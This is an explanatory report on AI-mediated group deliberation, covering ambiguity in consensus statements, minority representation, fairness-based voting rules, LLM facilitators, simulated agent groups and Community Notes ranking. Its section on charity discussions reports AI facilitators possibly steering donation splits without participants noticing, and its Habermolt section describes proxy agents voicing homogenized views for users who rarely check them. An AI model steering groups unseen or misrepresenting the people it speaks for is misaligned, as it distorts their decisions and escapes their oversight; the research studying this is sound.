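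The rubric and DELTA also measure different things. "Minimum wage should be raised" scores low on specificity, but readers will agree that it permits a small increase and forbids a cut, so its consequential ambiguity may be low. The net-zero rule has a definite standard and a date, yet readers would still disagree about what it requires. The warning about bland statements mainly concerns texts that commit people to very little, and such texts can still get low DELTA scores. A study of optimized statements would need to measure both how much a statement commits people to and how far they agree on what the commitment is.

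### When leaving a question open settles something

Ambiguity isn't always a defect. The best-known defence of agreements that leave something out is Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements, but it mostly defends agreement on what to do without agreement on why. If residents all want a 20 mph limit outside the primary school from September, their agreement is quite clear about consequences whatever their reasons, so its DELTA score would be close to zero. Sunstein also discusses the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires. A bland group statement is much more like this second case.

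*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) collects several other arguments for leaving consequences open, from law, education and other fields. Open terms let rules adapt to new circumstances, and they keep people thinking about what a rule is for. The paper cites the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who points to evidence that uncertainty on streets with fewer markings and signals can make drivers slow down and pay closer attention to pedestrians. An open term can also hold a coalition together. The paper calls it "coalition fracture" when a model fixes the meaning of a term whose openness had allowed people to cooperate. An AI mediator that replaced every loose phrase with a number could cause such a fracture in a group that was getting along well.

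But someone eventually has to apply the statement, and unclear texts seem to cause trouble later. Dong and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hall and Paschal on prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written contracts. Clarity scores predicted which contracts would be disputed. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, a guess based on the scores about which was disputed would be right about 75% of the time.

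Whether postponing a dispute counts as settling it depends largely on whether the parties know they are postponing it. Suppose ten residents endorse "speeds near schools should be reasonable", and the council then proposes a 20 mph limit. If all ten had been unsure whether the statement covered such a limit, they knowingly left the question open. If five were certain it did and five were certain it didn't, they endorsed two different policies, and half of them will feel cheated. Both groups have a disagreement score of 1.00 on this case, but the disagreement is entirely intra-rater in the first group and entirely inter-rater in the second.

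Besides knowing that a question is open, the parties need to accept how it will be answered. Legislators who write "reasonable" into a law usually know that courts will interpret it, and people can argue their case there and appeal. Residents who endorse a group statement may have no idea whether the council, a consultant or another language model will decide what it means. The same problem arises when an AI model is given principles that the public agreed on. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Clifford and colleagues that different systems applying the same written constitution agreed only 73% of the time. People who approved a broad principle may have left the hard cases to whichever model applies it.

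Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by barely a percentage point, and the wording of the question left real doubt about what a "Yes" would have authorised. If it had passed, the two sides would have had to argue about what voters had agreed to when one side could already claim a mandate. Canada later passed the Clarity Act, under which the House of Commons judges whether a question is clear enough before the referendum takes place. A group statement could get a modest version of this protection by adding a sentence that says what the group has left open, who will decide it and by when.

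## What happens to minority objections when statements are chosen for broad approval?

A statement can be clear and still ignore what the smaller side said. Suppose five people discuss compulsory voting. Three are in favour, and the other two object that fines would fall on people who can't leave work to vote. The statement "Voting should be compulsory, with a fine for anyone who stays at home" is clear, and three of the five will probably endorse it.

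Selecting statements for approval could easily produce one like this, so Tessler and colleagues checked how far the Habermas Machine's statements leaned towards the majority. They had many cases to examine, since 803 of the 1,047 rounds in their main cohorts began with some disagreement.

### Measuring the minority's influence

Tessler and colleagues put opinions and group statements on the same scale using T5, a language model that can convert a text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they found the direction in the embedding space from "disagree" to "agree". A text's position score is how far it lies along that direction.

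They then treated each group statement as a mixture of the two sides:

statement's score = *w* × minority's score + (1 − *w*) × majority's score.

Here *w* is the minority weight, which is 0 when the statement matches the majority's position and 1 when it matches the minority's. If the majority in the voting example has an average score of 0.6 and the minority −0.8, a statement scoring 0.2 has a minority weight of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A statement scoring 0.1 has a weight of about 0.36.

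In the trials, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the machine's first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, so the revision moved the average statement towards the minority by about 7% of the distance between the two sides. With a standard error of 0.03, the true revised weight could plausibly be from 0.30 to 0.42, so the minority probably gained something, but perhaps not much. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves towards the minority. Participants preferred the revised statements overall, which suggests that the majority didn't mind.

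People's opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. Depending on the cohort, the majority grew in 29–32% of the divided rounds and the minority in 20–26%. This asymmetry is stronger than it looks, because if everybody had been equally likely to switch, minorities would have grown more often than majorities. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could leave the majority but only one could join it. Tessler and colleagues tested whether people had drifted towards the majority because they had read so many statements on its side, and found no relationship.

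These results don't conflict, because the minority weight measures the text and the other figures describe its readers. A statement can give an objection extra weight and still persuade the people who raised it to drop it.

The 155 outside raters who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators saw no significant difference in how the two included the minority view. But the human mediators never received critiques, which raised the weight the machine's statements gave the minority, so the comparison doesn't show how the mediators would have done with critiques.

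### What the weight can't show

If the machine had simply written up the majority's view, the minority weight would have been close to zero, so the result is good evidence against the crudest version of the suspicion. Whether a particular objection survived is another matter. Here are three statements the voting group might have received:

- "Voting should be compulsory, but nobody should pay a fine because they couldn't leave work."
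- "Voting should be compulsory, although some of us disagree."
- "We should all think about how to improve turnout."

The first statement answers the objection, while the second only mentions that someone objects. They could easily get the same position score, because the score measures how strongly a text supports or opposes compulsory voting, not its reasons. The third statement takes no side, so its score might be around 0. That would give it a minority weight of 0.43, higher than the average for the machine's revised statements, even though it contains nothing the minority said. A system could therefore raise its minority weight just by writing vaguer statements, and the weight alone can't show whether some of the increase from 0.29 to 0.36 came from this.

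The position score is also a rough measure. The scores of participants' written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue, so they account for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. Averaging over hundreds of rounds removes much of this noise, but it also hides differences between rounds. The average could be 0.36 even if some minorities got nearly everything they wanted and others got nothing. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* criticises the result because influence on average does not guarantee the next group any influence.

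A more direct test would list the objections in the minority's critiques and ask the people who wrote them whether the revised statement answers each one, only mentions it, or leaves it out. Someone who shares Scanlon's concern for the single objector would want these responses reported individually rather than averaged.

### Eighteen models and 3,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to such a test, because its measure starts from individuals. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions by recruiting 300 Americans for each of ten questions. Five questions had two opposing sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

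Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, read a summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and said whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Asking people about every summary from every model would have cost too much, so the researchers used these ratings to train a judge, a small language model based on DeBERTa. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the person's four ratings. Its predictions correlated moderately with people's actual ratings, at about 0.48, while the best general-purpose model they tried reached only about 0.20. The judge then scored summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Their overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on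 a scale from 0 to 1, and didn't improve when the models were given more than about 100 opinions.

The researchers defined minorities in two ways. First, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who said yes counted as a minority. Second, they used embeddings to pick out opinions unlike their neighbours. Neither definition treats the smaller side of a yes-or-no question as the minority. On tariffs, the researchers applied the second method separately within each side, so a person could support tariffs along with many others and still count as a minority because of an unusual reason. One participant, for instance, thought tariffs were good because they would restart conversations about race.

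Summaries represented both kinds of minority less well than everyone else. One step on the 1-to-5 rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale.

| Who counts as a minority | Opinions summarized | Gap in the judge's score | Gap in rating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who say they differ from most, tariffs | 1,000 | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| People who say they differ from most, AI | 1,000 | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
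| Unusual opinions, tariffs | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual opinions, AI | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Unusual opinions, all ten questions | 300 | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Opinions picked at random, all ten questions | 300 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

In the study, the gap for unusual opinions was 34 times as large as the gap for randomly picked ones. This ratio is good evidence that the gap isn't due to chance, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because the average gap is less than a third of one rating step. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across all 18 models, so choosing a better model from the 2025 generation wouldn't have removed it.

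Some of the gap may come from the judge, which was trained mostly on common opinions. If it underestimates how well a summary reflects an unusual opinion, the measured gap will be too large. Some of the gap is also unavoidable in any short summary, because a view held by one person takes a sentence to state, just as a view shared by 500 people does. A summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out the participant who used AI to help him ferment kombucha. A council should worry much more if it misses the one resident who has noticed that a new crossing would block the fire station, but neither definition of a minority distinguishes between these two people.

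### How both results can be true

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their share, and 18 newer models under-represented them. A single statement can do both. Suppose only one of the two opponents in the voting group is worried about fines, and the other belongs to a religion that forbids voting. A statement might present the case against fines so fully that its minority weight is 0.40, exactly the opponents' share of the group, without mentioning religion. The religious member would correctly say that it doesn't represent her. The position score doesn't capture this because it treats the two opponents as one side, whereas the judge in the summarization study scores every person's opinion separately.

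Group size also affects how much room a statement has for minority objections. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials wrote 65 words on average, so five opinions fill about a page, and a 126-word statement can address each of them. A thousand opinions of that length would fill a book, and many more of them would be unusual, but the statement would have roughly the same amount of space for them.

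The procedures also differed. The 18 models summarized the opinions in one pass, while the Habermas Machine's participants could object to the result and get a new version. The machine's first statements gave minorities no more than their proportional weight, and minorities gained extra weight only after the critiques. This suggests, but does not prove, that the chance to object helps minorities more than a better summarizer would. Researchers could test this by letting the people worst represented by a large summary criticise it, then measuring the gap again.

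### Two members who rank the winner last

Measurements like these describe what usually happens. A voting rule can also guarantee something in every case, but the Habermas Machine's Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs, guarantees little to a minority. Suppose three members of a group rank three statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by three to two, so it wins. Two of the five people consider A the worst statement, even though B was everyone's second choice.

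Hervé Moulin's proportional veto gives a different result. In a group of *n* people with *m* statements, a coalition of *x* people can veto

⌈*xm*/*n* − 1⌉

statements, where the brackets mean rounding up. With five people and three statements, one person alone can veto nothing. Two people get 2 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.2, which rounds up to one veto, and three people get 0.8, which also rounds up to one. The two who dislike A veto it, and the three who dislike C veto that. No coalition large enough to veto B would want to, so B is the only statement left.

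Whether choosing B lowers average approval depends on how much people like B. Suppose everyone gives their favourite statement 10 points and their last choice 0, so that A averages 6. If everyone gives B 4 points, choosing B lowers the average by two points. If everyone gives it 7, B has the higher average, and the majority's choice, A, is the worse statement by either standard. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish them.

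### Vetoes over statements nobody has written yet

Counting vetoes doesn't work when a language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* measures a coalition's power against the model's typical output. Under the threshold given earlier, a fraction *p* of the population can block a statement only if they jointly prefer more than 1 − *p* of that output to it.

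The paper compares the proportional veto with the Schulze method using a model that writes a neutral statement 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Suppose a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone sees the neutral statements as interchangeable. The Schulze method ignores the number of near-identical statements, so the insult wins. Under the proportional veto, a group that prefers the neutral statements can block the insult if it makes up more than 1% of the population, because those statements are 99% of the output.

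This protection depends heavily on how often the model writes each statement. If the model wrote the insulting statement 60% of the time, even a minority of 49% couldn't block it, because they would need to prefer more than 51% of the model's output to it, and only 40% would be anything else. The paper acknowledges that the population must first find the model's distribution of statements broadly acceptable.

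With unlimited statements, it may be that every statement can be blocked by some coalition. The paper therefore requires a coalition to exceed the usual threshold by some slack, ε, before it can block a statement. A statement's critical ε is the smallest slack at which no coalition can block it, and the best possible value is zero. In the example with A, B and C, the two opponents of A make up 40% of the group and prefer two thirds of the statements to it. Together these fractions exceed 1 by about 0.067, which is A's critical ε.

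The procedure for finding a good statement is simple:

1. Have the model write a batch of statements.
2. Pick a person at random and strike out whichever remaining statement she likes least.
3. Repeat until only one statement is left.

The number of statements needed doesn't depend on population size, which is useful for national consultations, but it can be large. For a slack of 0.1, a batch of 30 has a 95% chance of containing at least one suitable statement. To be 95% sure of identifying one, whatever people's preferences are, the paper's formula requires about 10,800 statements. The Habermas Machine's batches of 16 or 32 may therefore often contain a statement that no coalition would block, but there is no guarantee that the machine can identify it.

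In simulations, much smaller batches were enough. GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each voting rule then selected a statement using only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, the hardest of the six topics for most rules, the average critical ε was 0.0008 for a veto-based rule, 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0865 for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. Random selection gave 0.0609. On the other five topics, the Schulze method averaged 0.003 to 0.004.

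The Schulze method did roughly ten times worse than the veto rule, but its violations were still small. On abortion, the strongest coalition against its winner typically exceeded the threshold by about one percentage point. The A, B and C example is much worse, so cases like it were presumably rare among these simulated voters. Real groups of five voting on four statements might produce them more often, but the simulations didn't cover that situation, and no real people took part.

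Language models did well when researchers asked them to write a common-ground statement for a varied population, but much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, statements that a GPT model wrote after reading 20 of these voters' statements had an average critical ε of 0.23 (lower is better), worse than the 0.18 for a voter's statement picked at random. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered this to 0.11, while the average for the veto rule was 0.001. The problem was far smaller on the other topics. The model seems to have written for the general public even though it had read the voters' statements, which gives a minority with unfashionable views good reason to worry.

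A statement can have a critical ε of zero without mentioning anybody's objection. The proportional veto removes the statements a coalition dislikes most, and a sentence such as "we should all think about how to improve turnout" can survive because nobody ranks it near the bottom.

### Several statements instead of one

Another way to keep an objection is to give it its own statement, as the statement-writing system PROSE does. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia describe PROSE in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), which builds on 2024 work by Fish and colleagues. PROSE produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. The organiser sets a total word limit, and each group of people controls a share of the words in proportion to its size.

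Suppose nine people hold one opinion, a tenth holds the opposite, and the slate of statements is limited to 100 words. Under the paper's rule, balanced justified representation, the nine get 90 words and the dissenter gets ten. Giving both opinions equal space would mislead readers about how common they are. Ten words may be enough for the dissenter to state an objection such as "fines would punish people who cannot leave work to vote."

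More precisely, the rule matches each person with one statement on the slate. Suppose a group controls enough words for some other statement, and all its members would rate that statement at or above a certain level. The rule then requires that at least one of them be matched with a statement they rate at or above that level. The group needn't persuade anyone else, and unlike the two opponents of A, it doesn't have to settle for a second choice.

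The guarantee depends on how well the language model writes statements and predicts people's ratings. If the predictions can be off by one level, a group may end up two levels below the guaranteed level. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible one, a group must be twice as large before the guarantee covers it.

In four tests, PROSE wrote slates of about 160 words from drug reviews and from suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o then used what people had written to estimate how they would rate the statement that represented them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was between 3.4 and 3.9 for PROSE, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for the alternatives. The 25th-percentile rating was at least 3.0 in every test for PROSE, and mostly between 2.0 and 2.8 for the alternatives. However, nobody asked the people themselves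 for ratings, and an average below 4 out of 6 is fairly modest for statements meant to speak for particular groups.

The tests compared slates only with other slates, so they can't show how much approval a group gains or loses by using a slate instead of a single statement. Representing individual members is also a different aim from winning broad approval. A statement that represents one dissenter perfectly may have a very low average rating across the whole group, and the slate includes it anyway. A council that reads the slate still has to choose a policy, but it will have seen the objection.

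### Fairness one token at a time

All these methods apply a fairness rule to finished statements. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply one while a language model writes the text, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. They represent each participant with a model prompted with that person's opinion, and treat the probability it assigns to a possible next token as a sign of how much the person would like the text to continue that way.

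The first of two proposed versions produces a lottery over complete statements, chosen to maximize the product of all participants' expected satisfaction. This product falls sharply if anyone's satisfaction is close to zero, so maximizing it keeps small groups from being ignored. It also formally guarantees that no coalition could take its proportional share of the probability, assign it to statements it chooses, and leave some of its members better off and none worse off.

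The other version writes a single statement and aims to make the least satisfied participant as satisfied as possible. It searches several tokens ahead, because a system that looks only at the next token tends to hedge. When every concrete word would displease somebody, the safest next word is a noncommittal one. A longer search can find a controversial claim together with the qualification that makes it acceptable. Blair and Larson have no formal guarantee for this version.

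Blair and Larson compared the single-statement version with the Habermas Machine on three questions from the original trials. They scored each statement by its highest perplexity among the participants' models, where low perplexity means a model finds the text easy to predict. Their best search method averaged 2.87, and the Habermas Machine's original statements averaged 15.69. The comparison favors the search, which was designed to lower that number, and the same small Llama model wrote the statements, stood in for the participants and did the scoring. The Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model, whose style Llama would naturally find harder to predict. Low perplexity also doesn't necessarily indicate agreement, since a platitude is easy to predict from anybody's point of view. In a separate test with 42 people, the link between these probabilities and people's actual ratings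 was, in Blair and Larson's words, "still somewhat low".

### The price in average approval

Suppose again that everyone in the group of five gives 10 points to their favourite statement, 4 to B and 0 to their last choice. The methods then produce quite different results.

| Method | Result | Average points | Points of the least satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | A | 6 | 0 |
| Proportional veto | B | 4 | 4 |
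| Best result for the least satisfied | B | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery | A with a chance of 60%, C with 40% | 5.2 | 4 before the draw, 0 after it |
| Slate | A with 60% of the words, C with 40% | 10, each person counting their own statement | 10, on the same basis |

The lottery loses less average approval than the veto, but only because it stops being fair once a statement is drawn. If A is drawn, the two people who ranked it last are no better off than under majority rule, and it would be hard to persuade them that the text is their consensus. The slate gets a perfect score even though the group hasn't agreed on anything.

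If everyone gives B at least 6 points, the lottery picks B with certainty, and B's average is at least as high as A's, so protecting the minority doesn't lower the average. How often real groups are in this position has hardly been studied. The closest evidence from human ratings comes from the 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine, where the choice of welfare function made little difference to the average or lowest rating. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* doesn't measure the loss in average approval either, but it suggests a way to limit it, by picking the statement with the best average rank among those that no coalition can block. In its simulations, the statement with the best average rank overall had a critical ε of less than 0.01 on every topic, so seeking a high average and protecting minorities may seldom conflict much.

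## Can a process look more inclusive or more unanimous than it is?

A voting rule can protect an objection only if somebody has expressed it. Whether people do so depends on the discussion, which AI models can now run or join. As a result, a process might feel inclusive to people who had no more say than before, and everyone in a group might give the same final answer for reasons other than agreement.

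### Dividing $7,200 between charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested AI facilitators in live text chats. The 879 participants, in groups of three, decided how to divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Each group had three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members divided a budget privately, talked for five minutes, then divided it privately again.

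The first study (68 groups) compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had a short prompt to help the group move towards consensus. The second study (225 groups) used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against a round with no facilitator. In one, the model summarized what people had said. In the other, called "principles", it looked for specific problems, such as a member staying quiet or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and responded with a question or a nudge.

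The measure of consensus was Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. With three people and three charities, the rescaled score works out as

score = 100 × B / (B + W),

where B is the variation between the charities' average shares and W is the variation between people's answers about the same charity (both as sums of squares). This can give odd results.

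| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First member's split | 70/20/10 | 34/33/33 |
| Second member's split | 60/25/15 | 33/34/33 |
| Third member's split | 80/10/10 | 33/33/34 |
| Consensus score | 95 | 0 |

Members of Group 2 almost completely agree, but they get the lowest possible score because no charity receives more than another on average. The score is higher when members share a strong preference between charities. The main result doesn't depend on this feature of the score. Parisi and colleagues also measured how far members' splits moved towards each other, and the facilitators made little difference to that either.

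| Second study, averages | No facilitator | Summaries | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

The researchers could not distinguish either strategy's effect on consensus from chance. Groups with the principles facilitator gained slightly less than groups with none, although the researchers call the effects "consistently positive". The smaller gain isn't necessarily a failure. The problem this facilitator reported most often was agreement that came too early or without reasons, and questioning quick agreement may lower the score while improving the discussion.

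### Paying people to agree

Participants knew that the researchers would rank groups by consensus score and give higher-scoring groups more weight in the final payout. A member who still disagreed therefore had a reason to hide it. In one transcript, a participant wants 70% for orphans' housing, another proposes 40%, and a third sides with the second. The first participant soon accepts 40%. That person may have been persuaded, or may have reasoned that a united group would direct more money. The final answers were private, but the incentive remained because the researchers calculated the score from those answers.

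The incentive was small, since the average discussion decided the use of about $8. It was the same in every condition, so the comparison between facilitators is fair, but the scores are poor evidence of how far people really agreed. The incentive may also have hidden some of the benefit of facilitation, if there was any. In the second and third rounds, at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended with a perfect score, which no facilitator could have improved. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and expect facilitation might matter more where people have conflicting interests. Giving every group equal weight in the payout would show how much of the agreement was due to the reward.

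### Feeling included

Participants in the second study significantly preferred facilitated discussions. Parisi and colleagues report that inclusivity was the main reason, but this is true only if you combine the comments on both facilitators. Among people who preferred the summary facilitator, 141 comments praised the recaps and 90 mentioned inclusivity. Among those who preferred the principles facilitator, 134 comments praised its questions and 106 mentioned inclusivity.

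Members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator, and Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong. Counting messages is a narrow way to measure inclusion, because someone who writes only three messages can have more influence if a facilitator makes sure the others respond to them. The researchers themselves recommend measuring influence and uptake in future. On the other hand, participants didn't report feeling more heard when they rated each round separately. The impression of greater inclusion appeared only when they compared rounds and explained their preference. (The paper's abstract also mentions greater trust in the process, but the survey has no question about trust.)

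The first study shows why developers should be careful about training facilitators on such preferences. GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100. Gemini wrote 539 words and Claude 226. Participants preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude, although they wrote slightly more when Claude facilitated. A facilitator trained on these preferences might learn to talk even more.

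### The same agreement on a different split

A consensus score doesn't measure what a group agrees on. In the second study, average consensus hardly differed between conditions, but the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summaries.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators give unusual proposals more prominence by repeating them. In one discussion from the first study, a participant proposed 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but offered to change. Gemini restated both proposals, pointed out that the second would leave the orphans with nothing, and later asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0. Everybody agreed. Gemini had also invited someone to argue for the orphans, but nobody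 did.

The evidence for steering is exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, there were 18 possible shifts to examine, but the reported significance level (p < 0.001) is strict enough to account for that. If the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the evidence, because they had just agreed on a split. A shift also may not be a distortion, since a good question can change people's minds for good reasons. But participants couldn't have noticed a shift, because each group discussed a given set of charities only once and never saw what it would have decided without the facilitator.

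### Silent people and talkative agents

Even among people, the measured rate of unanimity depends on whether silent members are counted. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 group chats about the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Counting everyone's last recorded answer, 24% of the groups reached full consensus, but the figure rises to 57% when only people who posted at least once are counted.

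Shao then replayed each discussion with AI agents, one for each participant. Each agent started from its participant's pre-discussion answer, but did not see the correct answer or what the participants had written. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and one that reasons at length before answering.

| Share of groups | People | Chat agents | Reasoning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
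| Full consensus, 45 groups where every person posted | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |
| Full consensus, all 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Agreed on the right answer, all groups | 11.0% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, all groups | 13.0% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
| Agreed on the right answer, reworded puzzle | – | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| Agreed on a wrong answer, reworded puzzle | – | 43.3% | 74.0% |

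The comparison on 45 groups is the fairest because agents in those groups almost never stayed silent. Shao chose it after seeing the results, but a separate comparison based on the answers people submitted gave nearly the same gaps, of 34 and 44 percentage points. When words such as "maple" and "candle" replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers, the reasoning agents still agreed almost every time, but now mostly on a wrong answer.

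To find out where the agreement came from, Shao hid the agents' messages from one another. Full consensus among chat agents fell from 87% to 31%, so they had mostly agreed because they read each other's answers. Among reasoning agents it fell only from 100% to 91%. They mostly agreed without seeing each other's messages, since copies of one model tend to solve a familiar puzzle in the same way. Agreement among four such agents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who reached the same answer independently.

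Simulated groups may agree too much on some tasks and too little on others, so a correction that assumes they always agree too much may not work. In a small test on a question of opinion, 20 students with and without experience of job-hunting discussed using AI in hiring, and the views of the two sides moved much closer together. In two of the three set-ups, agents standing in for the students closed the gap only about a third as much. The test had only five groups, so this result is tentative.

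### Groups with both people and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues put people and AI agents together in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, players in random pairs described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw their partner's sentence. Human players earned more money when the two sentences were more similar. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity between all 24 players' final sentences.

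| Share of agents | Number of people | Final similarity | Share of pairs made up of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 | 76% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 | 43% |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 | 24% |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 | 5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people converge, a moderate share disrupts convergence, and a large share restores consensus, but around the kind of descriptions the agents use. Players settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit" when there were few agents, and on triangles and squares when agents made up 75% of the group.

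The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents have similar scores, but people in the second group agreed significantly less with the final description when asked. The last column of the table helps explain the discrepancy. With 75% agents, only one pair in twenty consists of two people, so the score mostly reflects how similar the agents' sentences are to one another and to the people's. The agents' sentences were already similar to one another before the game began. People also moved towards the agents' wording, which made sense when most of their partners were agents and matching them was rewarded.

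Judging by the number of participants, there was apparently only one session for each share of agents, so some of the differences may be due to the particular people in each group. The disruption also depends on the model. When a weaker model supplied a third of the players, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. The task also differs from most political questions because a description of a shape is a convention, like driving on the left, and people may reasonably care more about matching each other than about which option they choose.

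### Agents that speak for absent people

On the Habermolt platform, each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join deliberations without consulting the user again. The agent writes an opinion, ranks possible group statements and may propose one of its own. When *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. The users may have had similar views, but the shared wording suggests that the opinions came partly from the model itself. If so, the 54 opinions represent fewer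 than 54 independent judgements.

Users can correct what their agents write, and a weekly email invites them to check. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had written an opinion for them, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When a new statement appears, the platform also places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent updates it. A statement can therefore move ahead of or behind others before any agent has considered it.

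The researchers also compared ten ways of choosing a consensus statement, using two language models as judges. The judges thought the platform's own method produced the statements that represented users best, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that designers must trade representation against specificity, but the judges disagreed about how much representation would be lost. One judge preferred the specific statements to a baseline in 26% of comparisons, against 62% for the platform's method. The other did so in 87% and 93%. Asking the users could have settled this, but the researchers did not do so.

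### How much satisfaction and unanimity reveal

People are the best judges of whether they liked a discussion, so their satisfaction is good evidence that they would accept a similar process again. It is much weaker evidence that the result was good, because they can't compare it with the decision they would have reached otherwise. More specific questions help, as in the shape game, where asking people whether they agreed with the final description revealed a problem that the similarity score had not shown.

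Unanimity is most informative when people could have answered differently and had nothing to gain by matching. Members of the charity groups could have answered differently, but they had something to gain by matching, so their perfect scores show that they could coordinate on a split, not that each of them thought it was right. Agents may agree even without a reward because they share a model, rather than because the people they represent agree. A four-to-one vote among five people who wrote their own opinions is better evidence of what those people would accept than a unanimous vote among their agents.

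## How do Community Notes and Polis score agreement across opposed groups?

When two people agree about almost everything, their approval of one more thing is weak evidence that it has some merit, because they may share a bias, as two copies of one language model may. Their approval is better evidence if they usually disagree, because a shared bias is then a less likely explanation. Bridging-based ranking therefore gives higher scores to items approved by people who usually disagree.

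Aviv Ovadya, who studies technology and democracy, argued in 2022 that social media feeds should rank posts by approval across divides. Ranking by clicks and replies rewards people for provoking the other side, whereas this approach would reward them for finding something both sides like. In 2023 he and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to other recommender systems and to governance. It also addresses a problem with counting votes, where the larger camp can supply all the approval an item needs, so an author who wants a high score can ignore everyone else.

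Community Notes had this problem when it began in 2021 as Birdwatch. According to Poynter (2021), a note at first needed only three ratings and a score of 0.5 to count as helpful. That February, Twitter raised the requirements to five ratings and 0.84. A high cut-off doesn't help much if raters choose which notes to rate, because a side that supplies 84% of a note's ratings can still get it labelled helpful on its own. Contributors did tend to approve notes from their own political side and reject those from the other. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Request a Note* that a majority rule is open to manipulation.

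In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers recalls that from early on they wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful, which made COVID a good test. Twitter replaced the majority rule with a bridging algorithm at the end of February 2022.

### The Community Notes formula

The algorithm predicts how each rater will rate each note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

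predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Each term accounts for a different reason why a rater might approve of a note.

- The global mean, μ, is the general level of approval across all ratings.
- The rater intercept, i_u, captures how generous a rater is. Somebody who calls nearly everything helpful has a high one, so her approval does less for any particular note.
- The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, are positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
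- The note intercept, i_n, is the approval left over after the other terms have explained what they can. X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

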